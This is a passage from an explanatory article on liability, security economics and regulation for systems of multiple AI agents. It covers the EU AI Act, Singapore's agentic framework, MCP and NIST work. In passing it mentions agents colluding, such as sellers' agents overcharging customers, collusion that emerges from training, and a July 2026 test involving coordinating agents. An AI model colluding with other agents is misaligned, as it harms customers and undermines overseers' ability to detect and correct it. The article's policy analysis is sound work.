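Some legal doctrines also require intent, which nobody may be able to attribute when collusion emerges from training. Product liability usually requires a defect, but in the experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus with a weaker model, Opus worked as its developer intended. When a failure spreads through a chain of well-behaved agents, a court may not recognise any single act as the cause. Some harms are visible only in statistics, so a customer who paid 4% too much because sellers' agents colluded may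 have no way to prove it.

The Oxford team suggests making organisations responsible for the insecure systems of agents they deploy in safety-critical fields. Responsibility would then not depend on what the agents intended. This is easiest to apply when one company runs the whole system, and much harder when five companies each deployed an agent that met the standard.

### Why do companies spend too little on shared security?

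The security of a marketplace is a public good, because everyone in it benefits, no matter who pays for it. Suppose ten companies run agents in the same marketplace, and better monitoring by one of them would cost it €10,000 and prevent €30,000 of harm, spread evenly over all ten. That company would spend €10,000 to save itself €3,000, so it has no financial reason to improve its monitoring, even though the ten companies together would be €20,000 better off.

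A group's weakest member often determines how safe the others are. If 19 companies each have an independent 99% chance of keeping an attacker out and a twentieth has a 50% chance, an attacker who tries all 20 has only a 41% chance of failing at every one. Even if the 19 were perfectly secure, that chance would rise only to 50%. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that regulators can't rely on their usual strategy of concentrating on the largest firms, and that voluntary guidance probably won't be enough.

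Companies also had no obligation to report weaknesses in AI systems and little incentive to do so, according to *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025). Defenders could therefore remain unaware of attacks already happening. The report recommends an independent international body to collect and share such information. It also compares shared safety tests to free antivirus software, which protects even people who never installed it.

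Limits set by the environment make this problem easier. A marketplace that enforces spending limits and message formats for every agent doesn't rely on each owner being careful, and its operator can charge all the owners for the cost. But such limits risk concentrating power. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that whoever runs the main identity registry or the dominant communication standard could control who gets to do business.

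### Where did the rules stand at the end of 2026?

The rules still dealt mostly with single models and single companies. In April 2026, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observed that the EU's AI Act doesn't mention multi-agent risks and that its provisions on general-purpose AI apply to the underlying model.

The most visible change since then is that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission could now demand access to the most advanced models, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. By October, these powers had faced their first test over "lab incidents", according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*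 (2026). In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Recent guidance also covers only one company at a time. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how an AI developer should divide four kinds of responsibility among its people: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. This could help in a case like the one in July 2026, when all the agents belonged to OpenAI and employees who had noticed the earlier board let the test continue. It doesn't settle who is responsible for harm arising between different companies' agents.

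Singapore has gone further in describing the problem. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, was the first written specifically for agents. As of April, the Oxford team knew of no other framework that acknowledged the risks of agents coordinating, including cascading errors and unintended coordination. But the framework is voluntary, so organizations can be expected to do too little, as they do with other public goods.

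The main technical standards are MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects them to one another. Neither sets enforceable limits on what agents may do or includes a way to detect collusion. MCP has required a recognised method of authentication since June 2025, but developers have adopted it unevenly.

In April 2026, the US standards agency NIST was developing security controls for systems of several agents but had not finished them. A separate NIST project had made agent authentication and identity a main research subject, and a paper on agents' identities and permissions was still out for consultation. Official work on identity is thus among the most advanced, but identity is also the area where a standard could unintentionally help agents collude. Deciding whether agents or platforms hold the private keys is much easier while a standard is in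 draft than after millions of agents have been given their own keys.
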